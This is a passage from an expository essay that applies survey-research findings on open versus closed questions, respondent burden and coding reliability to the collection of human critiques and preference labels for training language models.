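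58% of voters who heard the list chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered freely did. The 23-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error was about four points for each form. Only 8% of voters who heard the list named an issue outside it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely.

Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008) reports that 10% of voters chose the war in Iraq from the list, 8% health care, 8% terrorism and 6% energy policy. In the open version, 7% mentioned moral values, abortion or gay marriage, and another 7% mentioned taxes, socialism or the distribution of income. Less than 0.5% mentioned energy policy, although it had been prominent earlier in the campaign.

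The national exit poll had used the same five issues, and 63% of its respondents picked the economy. Because both closed polls offered the same list, their results would be close even if the list had distorted both. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that about six voters in ten cared most about the economy. High agreement among annotators who fill in the same checklist has the same weakness.

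The list also suited Obama voters better than McCain voters. Among Obama voters, 68% named the economy with the list and 50% without it. Among those who voted for the Republican candidate, John McCain, the figures were 46% and 18%. The list had no option for taxes, but 8% of McCain voters who answered freely mentioned taxes or redistribution, more than mentioned the war in Iraq (3%) or health care (2%). Given the list, some of them would probably have chosen "the economy" as the closest match. Someone who saw only the closed results would have concluded that the economy was the leading issue for both groups and missed what some McCain voters meant by it.

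Companies usually write their own annotation forms. By analogy with closed survey questions, a list of faults should work best for annotators whose concerns resemble those of the people who wrote it. Annotators with other concerns would still tick something, so the data would look complete even though those concerns were missing.

### Problems that people rarely volunteer

For a 1987 article in *Science*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked about 350 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One group answered freely. Interviewers offered the other group a deliberately unrepresentative list of four problems that hardly anyone was naming at the time: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They told this group that they could name a different problem if they preferred. Only about 2% of the first group named any of the four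 problems, while 60% of the second group chose one of them. The share naming the quality of public schools was about 1% in the first group and 32% in the second.

That result shows that allowing respondents to go beyond a list is not enough to undo the list's effect. It does not show that a third of Americans thought schools were the country's biggest problem, because the list left out the economy and other problems that people were naming, and some respondents probably chose the best option available.

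It would be just as wrong to conclude from the open version that almost nobody cared about schools. Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick had examined a similar puzzle in 1986, in *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions*. People can be very frightened of a danger and still name unemployment when an interviewer asks for the single most important problem.

The wording of an open question can also limit the answers people give. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) compared several open questions. In an internet survey of 906 adults in September 2009, about 49% of those who were asked the traditional question, on the most important problem facing the country today, named the economy or unemployment. Only 1% named the environment or global warming. When the researchers asked instead about the most serious problem facing the world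 in the future if nothing was done to stop it, the environment and global warming came first. Neither question mentioned the environment, and the words "country" and "today" had been enough to rule out a slow, global problem.

Schuman and Scott found something similar when they asked about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. About 1% volunteered the invention of the computer, but roughly 30% chose it from a list. Many people may have taken the open question to be about wars and assassinations. In their book on survey experiments, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), Schuman and Presser warn that the phrasing of an open question can "constrain responses in unintended ways". They see systematic comparison of open and closed versions as the only way to discover such constraints.

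The wording of a request for a critique probably matters in the same way. "Explain your choice" directs annotators to differences between the two landlord letters, so they may not mention a fault that both share. If they are asked "What is wrong with this letter?", they may leave out its merits. Neither wording prompts them to write that the user should have phoned a housing adviser instead of sending a letter. A developer who finds no such comment in thousands of critiques has therefore learned little about whether annotators would agree with it.

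### Why the format changes the answer

A closed list affects answers in at least three ways. It can bring to mind things people would not have thought of, such as the computer. It discourages them from mentioning anything else, as the card of work values did. It also shows them what kind of answer the researcher expects and how detailed it should be. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. Pew asked the other half to choose between domestic policy and "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose the war on terrorism, although it was only one part of foreign policy.

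Numerical answer options can also influence what people report. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) describes an experiment by Tourangeau and Smith on how many sexual partners people report. One closed version of the question emphasised low numbers and another emphasised high ones. Answers to an open version generally fell between those to the two closed versions. Respondents apparently took the range of options as a hint about what was normal.

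Annotators might tick an option called "factual error" less often than one called "invents a law", even for the same letter. A severity scale whose highest level is "dangerous medical advice" might make an invented law look minor. The survey results make both effects plausible, but their size among trained annotators is unknown. Trained annotators work from written guidelines, which could make them rely less on hints from the form.

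*Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* (Ferrario and Stantcheva) favours open questions because they avoid suggesting answers to people or leaving out relevant ones. But people answering in their own words can give only the answers they think of. Researchers call a consideration salient if it comes to mind easily, and salience depends on recent events and the question as well as on importance. The textbook chapter *An overview of question types* (Bolton and Brace, 2022) cautions that spontaneous answers are unlikely to reflect everything respondents know or feel, so interviewers keep asking "What else?" when they want a full list of the cereal brands a person has heard of.

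Earlier questions can also make a subject salient. Pew Research Center usually places open questions about national problems near the start of an interview. According to its *Questionnaire design*, people who have just answered closed questions on related topics are much more likely to mention those topics. An annotator who has just rated two letters for accuracy, tone and length may therefore write a critique about the same three qualities. Such a critique would repeat the developer's categories and add little to the ratings. Asking for the critique first would avoid this problem.

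Comparing two answers side by side should also affect what stands out to annotators. In the landlord example, the difference in length between A and B is obvious. An annotator who saw only letter A might not think about length at all, or only after checking the user's request. The comparison would help annotators notice faults that distinguish the answers, but not faults that both share.

People also have to find words for what they think. A survey respondent may feel that a policy is unfair without being able to explain why, and an annotator may sense that a letter sounds wrong but write only that it is "too long", which is easier to say and to defend. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) tested the concern that open questions measure how articulate people are instead of what they think. Almost everyone in the surveys answered such questions, and the few who didn't answer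 seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. This suggests that most people can write something, but it doesn't show that their answers are complete. Writing also takes effort, which causes further problems depending on how much time and motivation people have.

### Whether open answers reflect important concerns

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open comments, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. This matters for critiques, which would be a poor guide to people's priorities if open answers recorded only what happened to be on their minds. Geer also argued that closed questions had come to dominate surveys because open answers were harder and more expensive to code and analyse, not because anyone had shown that open answers measured opinion poorly.

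The finding gives developers some reason to take the contents of a critique seriously. If an annotator writes that letter B invents a law, the invented law probably matters to that annotator. But annotators might leave out many other things that matter to them just as much, so an omission doesn't show that they consider something unimportant.

Open and closed questions can both miss concerns. People seldom report a concern that is missing from a closed list, and they may not mention one in response to an open question even if they would readily acknowledge it when asked directly. A developer who assumes that annotators don't mind a rude tone because they didn't mention it could train a policy that gives accurate, brief answers in a rude tone.

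Counting mentions across many critiques does not solve this, because people volunteer some concerns much more readily than others. In 2008, the share of people who volunteered the economy as an answer was about 60% of the share who chose it from a list. The same ratio was 36% for accomplishment at work, 10% for advancement and 4% for public schools. These ratios reflect both what people forgot in the open version and what the list added in the closed one, but no single correction factor would fit all of them. If critiques behave similarly, a developer who weights each fault by how often annotators mention it will underweight some faults far more than others.

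Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence from Schuman and Presser that when open questions and well-constructed closed ones disagree, the closed answers are sometimes more valid, both in classifying people and in showing how their answers relate to other variables. This evidence does not support the four-problem list in the *Science* article, which would not qualify as well-constructed.

Looking back on hundreds of such experiments, Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, wrote that two versions of a question each reveal something different about public attitudes. He rejected both survey fundamentalism, the belief that poll percentages are a literal picture of public opinion, and survey cynicism, the belief that they are worthless because clever wording can produce any result. On this view, the two figures for the economy in 2008 are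 both correct, because 58% is the share of voters who thought it outweighed four other issues and 35% is the share who thought of it first. Likewise, one developer training on ticked faults and another training on written ones would be using answers to different questions, even if the annotators and letters were the same.

Schuman also used split samples to settle arguments. When a medical research society asked his centre to survey opinion on experiments with pound animals, he agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides could not agree on the wording of two questions, so he tested both versions of each. The wording made little difference to one question but clearly affected responses to the other, and the two sides had to decide how to report that result. An annotation team could do the same at little extra cost by giving random halves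 of its annotators different forms for the same pairs of answers.

### Using open answers to build a closed list

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld argued in 1944 that a full research programme needs both open and closed questions, and survey researchers have since combined them in several ways. One way is an open pilot, in which researchers ask a small sample to answer in their own words. They then use the most common answers as the options for a closed question in the main survey. Pew Research Center recommends this method because it can reveal concerns the researchers had not known about.

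Singer and Couper suggest going further and putting the open question to a random sample of the population that the main survey will cover. In their example, researchers planning a survey on abortion need to know what people count as abortion before writing the answer options. Some people might include preventing conception after unprotected sex, or even contraception. Schuman had suggested finding this out by talking to groups with extreme views. A random sample would also produce the middle positions and give some idea of how common each position is.

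For annotation, this would mean collecting critiques of a few thousand answers, grouping the complaints, and making a checklist for the other annotators. The checklist costs less to fill in and analyse than critiques, and it reminds annotators of faults they might otherwise forget. Some developers similarly turn critiques into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers.

The work-values experiments suggest that such a list can miss a lot. Schuman and Presser drew their revised options from open answers to the same question, but those options still missed 42% of what the next respondents said. They had kept some options for theoretical reasons, so a list based only on frequency might have done better. Any short list will leave out rare concerns, and in annotation a rare fault can be the most serious. If one letter in 2,000 reveals the tenant's medical history, a pilot with 1,000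 letters will more likely than not contain no such letter.

Lists also go out of date. Schuman and Presser wrote that eliminating open questions "would be a serious mistake", partly because researchers need them to notice new kinds of answer when events move quickly. A policy also changes quickly during training. Once it learns to stop inventing laws, it may start citing real laws that do not apply, and a checklist from the first month would have no option for that. It would be sensible to repeat the open pilot with answers from the current policy, though the survey experiments do not show how often.

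### The random probe

In 1966, Schuman proposed a different way to combine open and closed questions, the random probe. Everyone answers the closed questions, and the interviewer follows up on a random subset of the answers by asking what the respondent meant or why they chose that answer. Researchers record and code only those explanations, which keeps the cost down. Because the subset is random, they can generalise from it to the whole sample.

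Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference labels and asks for a written reason after a random 2% of them. If 20% of the 2,000 explanations mention length, annotators would probably have given length as a reason for between 18% and 22% of all the choices. This range assumes that the explanations are independent, so the uncertainty is greater if a few annotators wrote most of them. A random probe is much less useful for rare reasons, because a reason behind one choice in a thousand would appear in only about two of the 2,000 explanations. The developer would also still not know the reason behind any particular label among the other 98,000.

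Random probes can also expose misunderstandings and mistakes. Singer and Couper asked people whether they would let researchers use data that a web survey records automatically, such as how long each answer takes. The researchers had explained that they never tracked anyone's browsing, but many people wrote that they feared someone would tamper with their computer. From the closed answers alone, their refusals would have looked well considered. In another study, the written reasons showed that the codes for "willing" and "unwilling" had been swapped for the entire dataset. More often, individual respondents chose 9, meaning very willing, and then explained why they would probably not take part.

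Annotation data could contain all of these errors. An annotator who selects A and then writes "A invents a law" has either clicked on the wrong letter or mixed up the two responses. A developer could use a random probe to estimate how often this happens and how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from slips rather than different standards, which labels alone cannot distinguish. This would directly extend how survey researchers already use the method, but its success would depend on annotators giving their real reasons.

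Asking people for reasons can also change their judgments. Singer and Couper describe a web experiment in the Netherlands in which all respondents answered the same closed questions about immigrants, but half also had an optional text box for explaining their choices. Those with the box expressed significantly more positive views. The box may have led them to think harder about the questions and so moderate their views.

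In Schuman's design the follow-up probe comes after the closed answer, so it cannot influence that answer unless the respondent expects it. A survey respondent may get only a few probes, but an annotator who judges hundreds of pairs a week will soon learn to expect them, and may start choosing whichever answer is easier to justify. In the landlord example, that could favour letter B, because anyone can count the words in letter A but checking a law takes research. A developer could test for this by never probing a random group of annotators and comparing their labels with everyone else's.

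## The burden of writing an answer

An annotator who prefers letter A can simply click on it. Explaining the choice takes longer, because the annotator has to decide which faults mattered and put them into words. Survey researchers use the term "respondent burden" for the time, effort and strain of answering.

*Response Burden* (Yan and Williams, 2022) traces the idea of response burden to Norman Bradburn, who argued in the late 1970s that burden depends both on the task and on how the respondent perceives it. Bradburn named four sources: the length of the interview, the effort it requires, the stress it causes, and how often people are interviewed. He also expected people to accept more burden if they thought the data were important. Yan and Williams add that burden changes over time. People form an expectation when they receive the request, revise it as they meet hard questions, and remember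 the experience when the next request arrives. Time alone is an imperfect measure of burden. In a four-week study they cite, participants used an app repeatedly, and the time they spent was not closely related to how they felt about the task.

Burdened respondents may quit or skip questions, which leaves gaps that a developer can count. They may also satisfice, which means giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of the best one, and the resulting data look complete. Jon Krosnick applied this idea to surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). A careful respondent searches their memory for everything relevant and weighs it before answering, while a satisficer does this incompletely or not at all. With the landlord letters, a mild satisficer might compare length and tone without looking up the law that B cites. A more extreme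 one might click on whichever letter is on the left and write, "This response is clear and helpful."

### What writing costs respondents

Risner (2011), in *Surveys as Communication*, randomly assigned 400 students at Michigan State University to answer ten questions in either open or closed form about universal health care, same-sex marriage, sharing copyrighted music or space exploration. The open version took about 25 minutes on average and the closed one about 13. Both times include a set of closed questions that everyone answered afterwards, so the difference comes from the ten questions, and writing added roughly 73 seconds to each.

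The students who wrote their own answers felt they had expressed themselves more fully. They were slightly more tired, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They enjoyed the survey about as much as the other students but were less willing to take another from the same sponsor.

These effects varied by topic. On health care, students rated their self-expression at 5.1 out of 7 with open questions and 4.4 with closed ones. On space exploration, which meant little to most of them, both groups rated their self-expression at about 4.6. Their willingness to take part again was 3.7 with open questions and 4.6 with closed ones. An annotator who judges a stranger's letter to a landlord is probably in a similar position to the students who wrote about space, because the task is mostly effort and offers little chance to express a conviction.

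The burden grows when people have to write many answers. Risner cites an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak in which 75% of people continued with a web survey when told it would take 10 minutes, but only 63% when told it would take 30. Answers to open questions were also shorter in the longer surveys. Annotators may write critiques for hours at a time, far longer than any of these surveys lasted.

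Many people skip open questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examines 92 open questions put to its online panel between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of respondents skipped them, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. Only 3% of Democrats skipped a question about whom they wanted as their presidential candidate, but 52% of respondents skipped one about what else would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and White people. The researchers used estimated response time to measure mental effort. The median skip rate was twice as high for questions that took moderate effort as for easy ones, and three times as high for hard ones.

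By this measure, "What is wrong with this letter?" should be easier to answer than the inequality question, since the annotator has the letter in front of them. It becomes hard when the annotator has to do research to find the fault, as with the invented law.

#### The effect of an optional box

Researchers have often assumed that an optional comment box does no harm, because anyone can ignore it. Malte Luebker tested this in an experiment on a German salary-comparison website. The experiment was published in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, a journal issue edited by Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021). He asked 22,306 visitors whether they would advise a young person to enter their occupation. One group saw only this closed question. Another also saw a small, optional box beside it for giving reasons in a few keywords. A third saw the same box on the next page.

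| Version | Chose to skip the closed question | Quit the survey | Wrote a meaningful comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 16.6% | 0.9% | – |
| Box beside the question | 42.0% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Box on the next page | 17.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Placing the comment box beside the closed question more than doubled the share of people who skipped the question. Luebker lost roughly 3.7 answers to the closed question for each meaningful comment he gained this way. Placing the box on the next page produced almost as many comments and avoided most of that loss, though slightly more people quit.

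The setting probably made the effect unusually large. Visitors had come to compare salaries, and the skip button took them straight to their results. In other studies he cites, at least two-thirds of respondents, and sometimes four-fifths or more, gave useful answers to follow-up questions. Annotators are in a different position from these visitors because they are paid and usually can't skip the label. If a compulsory text box puts them off, they are more likely to choose carelessly than to leave the label blank. A developer who wants both a label and a critique could still use the two-page layout, so that annotators choose before they see the box.

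The comments had a median length of 36 characters, but some were informative. Retail workers were especially likely to advise against their own job. They complained of low pay and awkward hours, as one might expect, but also of disrespectful customers, which Luebker says would not have been obvious to the researcher.

### Who writes and who skips

Some kinds of people skip open questions more than others. This causes nonresponse bias, meaning the remaining answers do not represent everyone who received the question. If people skipped at random, the missing answers would shrink the sample without distorting it.

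Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) covers 30 open-ended questions that the center asked its panel between 2018 and 2021. The median skip rate was 13%. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less education skipped more often than men, older adults, White adults and people with more education. The median was 13% for both Republicans and Democrats, including people who leaned towards either party, but 31% for people who leaned towards neither. The written answers would therefore underrepresent this last group.

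*Open-Ended Survey Questions* (Miller and Lambert, 2014) covers 27,212 arts graduates who had completed an online survey. Of these, 68% answered an open question near the beginning, 79% answered one in the middle and 24% answered one near the end. The last figure may reflect the wording as much as fatigue, since that question only asked whether there was anything else people wanted to say. Graduates who were over 50, had no dependent children, or were retired or looking for work were more likely to answer all three, perhaps because they had more time. The people who wrote answers also had lower incomes.

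People who wrote answers were also less satisfied, but this depended on the question. Those who answered the first question, which asked what the institution could have done better, had rated their education 3.40 out of 4, compared with 3.57 among those who left it blank. The gap was much smaller for the last question, and there was none for the middle one, which asked how their training related to their current work. Miller and Lambert suggest that people with negative feelings are more willing to comment. Satisfied graduates also have little to say about what went wrong. Asking annotators for merits as well as faults would reduce this second effect.

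Results for some groups differ between studies. Women were more likely than men to write in the alumni survey and on the salary website, but less likely in Pew's panel. More educated people were more likely to answer Pew's questions, but education had no clear effect on whether visitors to the salary website left a comment. A developer therefore cannot apply a correction from one survey to a set of critiques collected elsewhere.

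Fluent people also write more when they do answer. In Pew Research Center's panel, people with a postgraduate degree wrote an average of 107 characters, compared with 74 for those with no more than a high-school diploma. A model trained to imitate written text normally learns from every word, so longer answers influence it more. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of answers, the postgraduates would still supply 59% of the text. By contrast, each preference label counts once, however easily the annotator writes.

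Longer answers are not necessarily more informative. On the salary website, smartphone users' comments were about a third shorter than those typed on computers, but they covered as many themes. Luebker cites "hard work, little money", which makes two points in four words, while a longer comment about poor pay for electrical trades in one region makes only one. Weighting each critique equally, or counting distinct points instead of words, would stop the most fluent annotators from dominating.

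Companies that pay for every critique can avoid most blank answers, but people who dislike writing will still tend to turn down the job or quit. In Risner's experiment, students who were anxious about writing reported more fatigue. The pool of annotators may therefore over-represent people who write easily.

### How annotators wrote the HelpSteer3 critiques

The chip-maker NVIDIA collected one of the largest public sets of critiques written by people. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries judged models' answers to requests about general topics, science, programming and languages other than English. Two outside companies recruited them. Annotators for science and programming needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer.

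Three to five annotators judged each task. Each annotator saw two answers to the same request, one after the other, and wrote a critique of each. The critiques had to be 2 to 10 sentences long, or 50 to 250 words, and in English whatever the language of the answer. Annotators began each critique with a fixed sentence rating the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They could look over both answers before finalising their critiques, which Wang and colleagues say kept them from being too harsh about minor faults.

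The fixed opening adds a closed question to an open one. This gives developers a rating they can compare across annotators, but it also sets helpfulness as the subject. Someone who finds an answer useful but condescending has to decide whether the tone makes the answer less helpful before writing about the tone.

The critiques in the final dataset average 438 characters, or about 73 words, roughly four times as long as the answers in Pew's panel. Critiques of code average 519 characters, and critiques of answers in other languages average 339. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators who check code find more concrete faults to report, whereas requests in other languages tend to be straightforward. Having to write in English may also have shortened some critiques. The dataset has three critiques for each of 81,642 answers. At 25 words a minute, writing all these critiques would take about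 12,000 hours, not counting time spent reading, checking facts or writing critiques that NVIDIA later discarded.

A later stage shows how paid annotators can save effort. Wang and colleagues asked other annotators to revise the answers according to the critiques, but early on, many ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought necessary. In a sample of 3,274 answers, these edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. Without comparing the edits with the critiques, a developer might have concluded that people preferred shorter answers.

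Annotators can also have a language model write for them. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports a survey in which 34% of participants from a popular online research platform said they used language models to help answer open questions. The researchers also compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT with answers generated by models, and found the models' answers more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. Critiques written by models would lose some of the disagreement and annoyance that distinguish people, and a developer would wrongly record them as human. NVIDIA prohibited annotators from using language models, and both recruitment companies took steps to prevent it. Rules and checks reduce the problem, but the temptation to use a model grows with the amount of writing required.

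#### Filtering by agreement

Before training any models, Wang and colleagues kept only the three critiques of each answer whose helpfulness ratings agreed most. They dropped the task if even those three disagreed widely, such as when one annotator found the answer perfectly helpful and another only slightly helpful. They had read some of the early critiques and concluded that outliers, such as someone who finds an answer slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful, tended to be mistaken.

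An outlier could also be the only annotator who checked the facts. Suppose five people judge letter B, which is short, polite and based on an invented law. Four don't look up the law and rate the letter perfectly helpful. The fifth looks it up, rates the letter slightly helpful, and writes that the law does not exist. The filter would discard the most valuable critique of the five. Wang and colleagues may well be right that most outliers are careless, but a rule based on agreement can't identify the exceptions. Asking another annotator to check the specific claim would be a better test, and it is possible only because the fifth annotator wrote the claim down.

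The filter also suppresses minority standards. Suppose 20% of annotators consider a type of answer slightly helpful because of its tone, while the other 80% consider it perfectly helpful. With five annotators per task, the minority's critiques survive only if at least three of the five hold that view, which happens in 5.8% of tasks. The minority would therefore write about 6% of the surviving critiques. If 40% of annotators held the view, they would write 32%.

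Some diversity survives because the filter compares ratings, not reasons. Three people can all rate a letter mostly helpful and each name a different fault. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping three critiques instead of one.

Coyne's distinction between annotators' roles implies that the filter makes sense if annotators are applying NVIDIA's idea of helpfulness, but not if they are showing how different people judge an answer. Discarding the outlying critiques removes evidence of whether annotators disagreed because of slips, misunderstandings or different values. It also wastes money, since two of every five critiques go unused when five annotators judge a task. Developers could instead keep every critique, mark the outliers, and decide later which critiques to train on.

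### Labels and critiques on a fixed budget

Lambert's textbook puts the cost of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. The cost of adding a critique depends mainly on how much longer the annotator takes.

Suppose a developer pays annotators $30 an hour. Reading two answers and choosing one takes three minutes, so a label costs $1.50. Writing 73 words about the choice, at 25 words a minute, takes about three more minutes, which raises the cost to about $3. These times are assumptions, but the doubling is similar to the difference between Risner's open and closed questionnaires.

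| Design | Pairs judged | Labels | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 6,667 | 6,667 | 0 |
| Critiques for a random tenth of pairs | 6,061 | 6,061 | 606 |
| A critique with every label | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Five annotators per pair, all writing critiques | 667 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

Under these assumptions, an annotator gives up one label for each critique they write. Asking for a critique every time halves the number of labels, which widens the margin of error of any estimate based on them by about 41%. In return, the annotator can state a reason that took at least 16 noisy labels to identify in the earlier example.

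That advantage shrinks as critiques accumulate. The first few hundred may show that annotators care about invented laws, missing deadlines and a threatening tone, but the next thousand will mostly repeat those points. A developer who wants to know which criteria people use should therefore start with critiques of a random tenth of the answers, which means collecting only 9% fewer labels. Training a model to correct particular answers requires a critique of each one, which reduces the number of labels further.

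Hard cases could change how labels and critiques compare in effort. Checking the law in letter B might take ten minutes, whether or not the annotator writes anything. An annotator paid per label has an incentive to skip that step, so a label is quick partly because it may leave out the checking that would make it accurate.

#### When giving reasons improves the choice

Requiring reasons might make annotators more careful. Someone who has to explain why B is worse has an incentive to look for its faults, and may notice the invented law before choosing a label. Writing the critique would then improve the label as well as add information to it.

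The earlier estimate was that annotators are wrong about 18% of the time and that a label carries at most 0.31 bits. By that estimate, one careful label would have to carry 0.62 bits to be worth two quick ones, which requires an error rate of about 7%. Reducing errors to 10% would raise the figure to 0.53 bits and offset about two-thirds of the extra effort of writing. The information in the critique would only have to make up the rest.

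Writing a reason does not always improve judgment. The optional text box in the Dutch survey on immigrants changed people's answers, but not necessarily for the better. An annotator might also click first and invent a plausible reason afterwards, which takes less effort than reconsidering. The benefit seems most likely for faults that people can verify, such as a false citation, and least certain for matters of taste. Developers could measure this benefit by including pairs with known faults, asking a random half of annotators for reasons, and comparing how often each group chooses correctly.

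### Comments that users make unasked

Users also criticise answers without being asked or paid. Someone who receives the 160-word letter might reply, "I said under 100 words," and someone who receives letter B might reply, "That law doesn't exist." Because these users wanted the letter for a real purpose, they know whether it suited their situation, which a hired annotator can only guess.

Such comments are fairly common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, read a sample of conversations with chatbots and found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of them. They then automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations, and training on these examples improved their baseline models. Although people wrote the comments, any errors the software made in identifying feedback became part of the data.

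Later results are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations and tested whether models learn more from the content of a user's complaint than from the fact that the user was unhappy. Using the content helped on a benchmark of short questions written by researchers, but not on one with longer and more complex requests. The usefulness of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. If a user asks for "a letter" and then complains that it is too formal, the complaint may add a requirement instead of identifying a mistake.

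Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported more positive results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In one method, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's follow-up message, and the policy learns to prefer the rewritten version. Another method uses a user's earlier conversations to estimate what that person would like. Both outperformed the baselines at following instructions and adapting to individual users. In the first method, a person supplies the criticism, but a model interprets it and writes the correction. If the model responds to a complaint of "too stiff" by adding jokes, the policy will learn to add them.

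Unsolicited comments have the same selection problem as optional survey questions, and it is probably worse because users don't see a box inviting them to comment. Suppose 1,000 users receive a letter that cites an invented law. Fifty look up the law, another 200 think the letter sounds stiff, and half of each group complains. The developer receives 25 comments about the law and 100 about the tone. Counting comments would make tone look four times as important, even though the false citation affected every user. Most of the 875 people who said nothing didn't know the law was invented, so their silence doesn't show that they approved of the letter.

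Users also stop commenting once they give up. Someone who leaves immediately supplies no comments but may be more dissatisfied than someone who corrects a letter three times before leaving. Developers could estimate what is missing by asking a small random sample of users about the answers they received, including users who had made no comment. This would bring back some of the burden, but only for the sample.

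## How reliably free text can be coded

A developer who has collected 10,000 critiques of landlord letters still has to work out how many report an invented law. One annotator writes "that statute isn't real", another "made-up reference" and a third "I'd double-check the legal bit". These comments share no important words, so someone has to decide whether they make the same complaint. Survey researchers call this work coding, which means sorting free text into categories that they can count. Developers can also use the categories from annotators' critiques in training.

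Coding free text always discards some information. The code "factual error", for instance, doesn't record that an annotator was unsure. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data* draws on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of surveys of the US electorate. It argues that some loss is unavoidable, but that the researchers who write the codes can often control what they lose.

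### The steps of coding

ANES's *2008 Open Ended Coding Project* sets out a procedure for producing codes that other people can trust. It starts with a codebook, which lists the categories, defines each one and gives rules for applying them. The categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every answer. A codebook for landlord letters would have to specify whether "factual error" includes citing a real law that doesn't apply to the case, and whether a suspected error counts.

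Coders also need a rule for dividing the text. "Too long, and the law is fake" contains two complaints, and a coder who treats them as one will record something different from a coder who splits them. When dividing the text requires judgment, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* testing separately whether coders split it in the same places.

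Next, the coders practise on a sample. Their disagreements show which rules are unclear, and the researchers then revise the codebook. These practice answers should not count towards the final test of agreement, because the coders have already discussed them.

In the main round, two or more people code the same answers without consulting each other. Under the ANES procedure, coders send questions to one designated person, who replies to all the coders at once. ANES recommends double-coding every answer, whereas psychologists typically double-code 10% to 30% and divide the rest among the coders. To test the reliability of one coding scheme, Pew Research Center (2020) had researchers code 57,599 open answers three times each.

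The last step is adjudication, which means settling disagreements between coders. ANES returns them to the original coders, who explain their reasons and agree on a single code. Other teams bring in a third coder or defer to an expert "gold-standard" coder.

Published studies often report how well coders agreed without fully explaining the rules they followed. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined 956 articles from four psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Of these, 79% reported an agreement statistic, but only 23% provided a sufficiently detailed coding manual.

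### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 critiques and mark the ones that report a factual error.

| | Coder 2 marks it | Coder 2 doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 marks it | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Coder 1 doesn't | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 critiques. However, they would often have agreed even if they had marked critiques at random, because neither of them marks many. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

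κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two coders' decisions were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.28 × 0.27 + 0.72 × 0.73 ≈ 0.601. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

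α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The coders disagree on 15% of critiques. Together they made 200 decisions, 55 of which were "factual error". Two decisions drawn at random from the 200 would differ with probability 2 × 55 × 145 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.401, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.401 ≈ 0.63. The two measures are nearly equal here, but alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing codes, and with ordered scales. *Value Imprint* reports an alpha of 0.85 among its five researchers. On a severity scale, alpha can count confusing "minor" with "serious" as a bigger disagreement than confusing "minor" with "moderate".

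Researchers disagree about whether 0.62 is good enough. One convention treats 0.61 or higher as substantial agreement, while many researchers require 0.70. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before the test and setting it higher where wrong codes could do serious harm. The table may be more useful to a developer than either statistic. Of the 35 critiques that at least one coder marked, both marked only 20, so a developer looking for reports of factual errors would get a noticeably different list from each coder.

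Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Suppose the coders again agree on 85 critiques, but both mark the category in only two and neither marks it in 83. With the other 15 split as before, kappa falls to 0.13. Raw agreement of 85% would therefore be almost no evidence that coders can reliably identify a rare fault, such as revealing a tenant's medical history.

Easy cases, by contrast, raise kappa. If the original batch also contained 100 blank critiques, and both coders marked all of them "blank", kappa across the three categories would rise from 0.62 to 0.87, although the coders would be no better at recognising factual errors. Conry-Murray and colleagues found in simulations that a missing-data category can inflate kappa in this way, and that repeating the test can also inflate it. They call such practices "kappa-hacking". Reporting agreement separately for each fault, with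 blank critiques excluded, would avoid the inflation caused by blanks.

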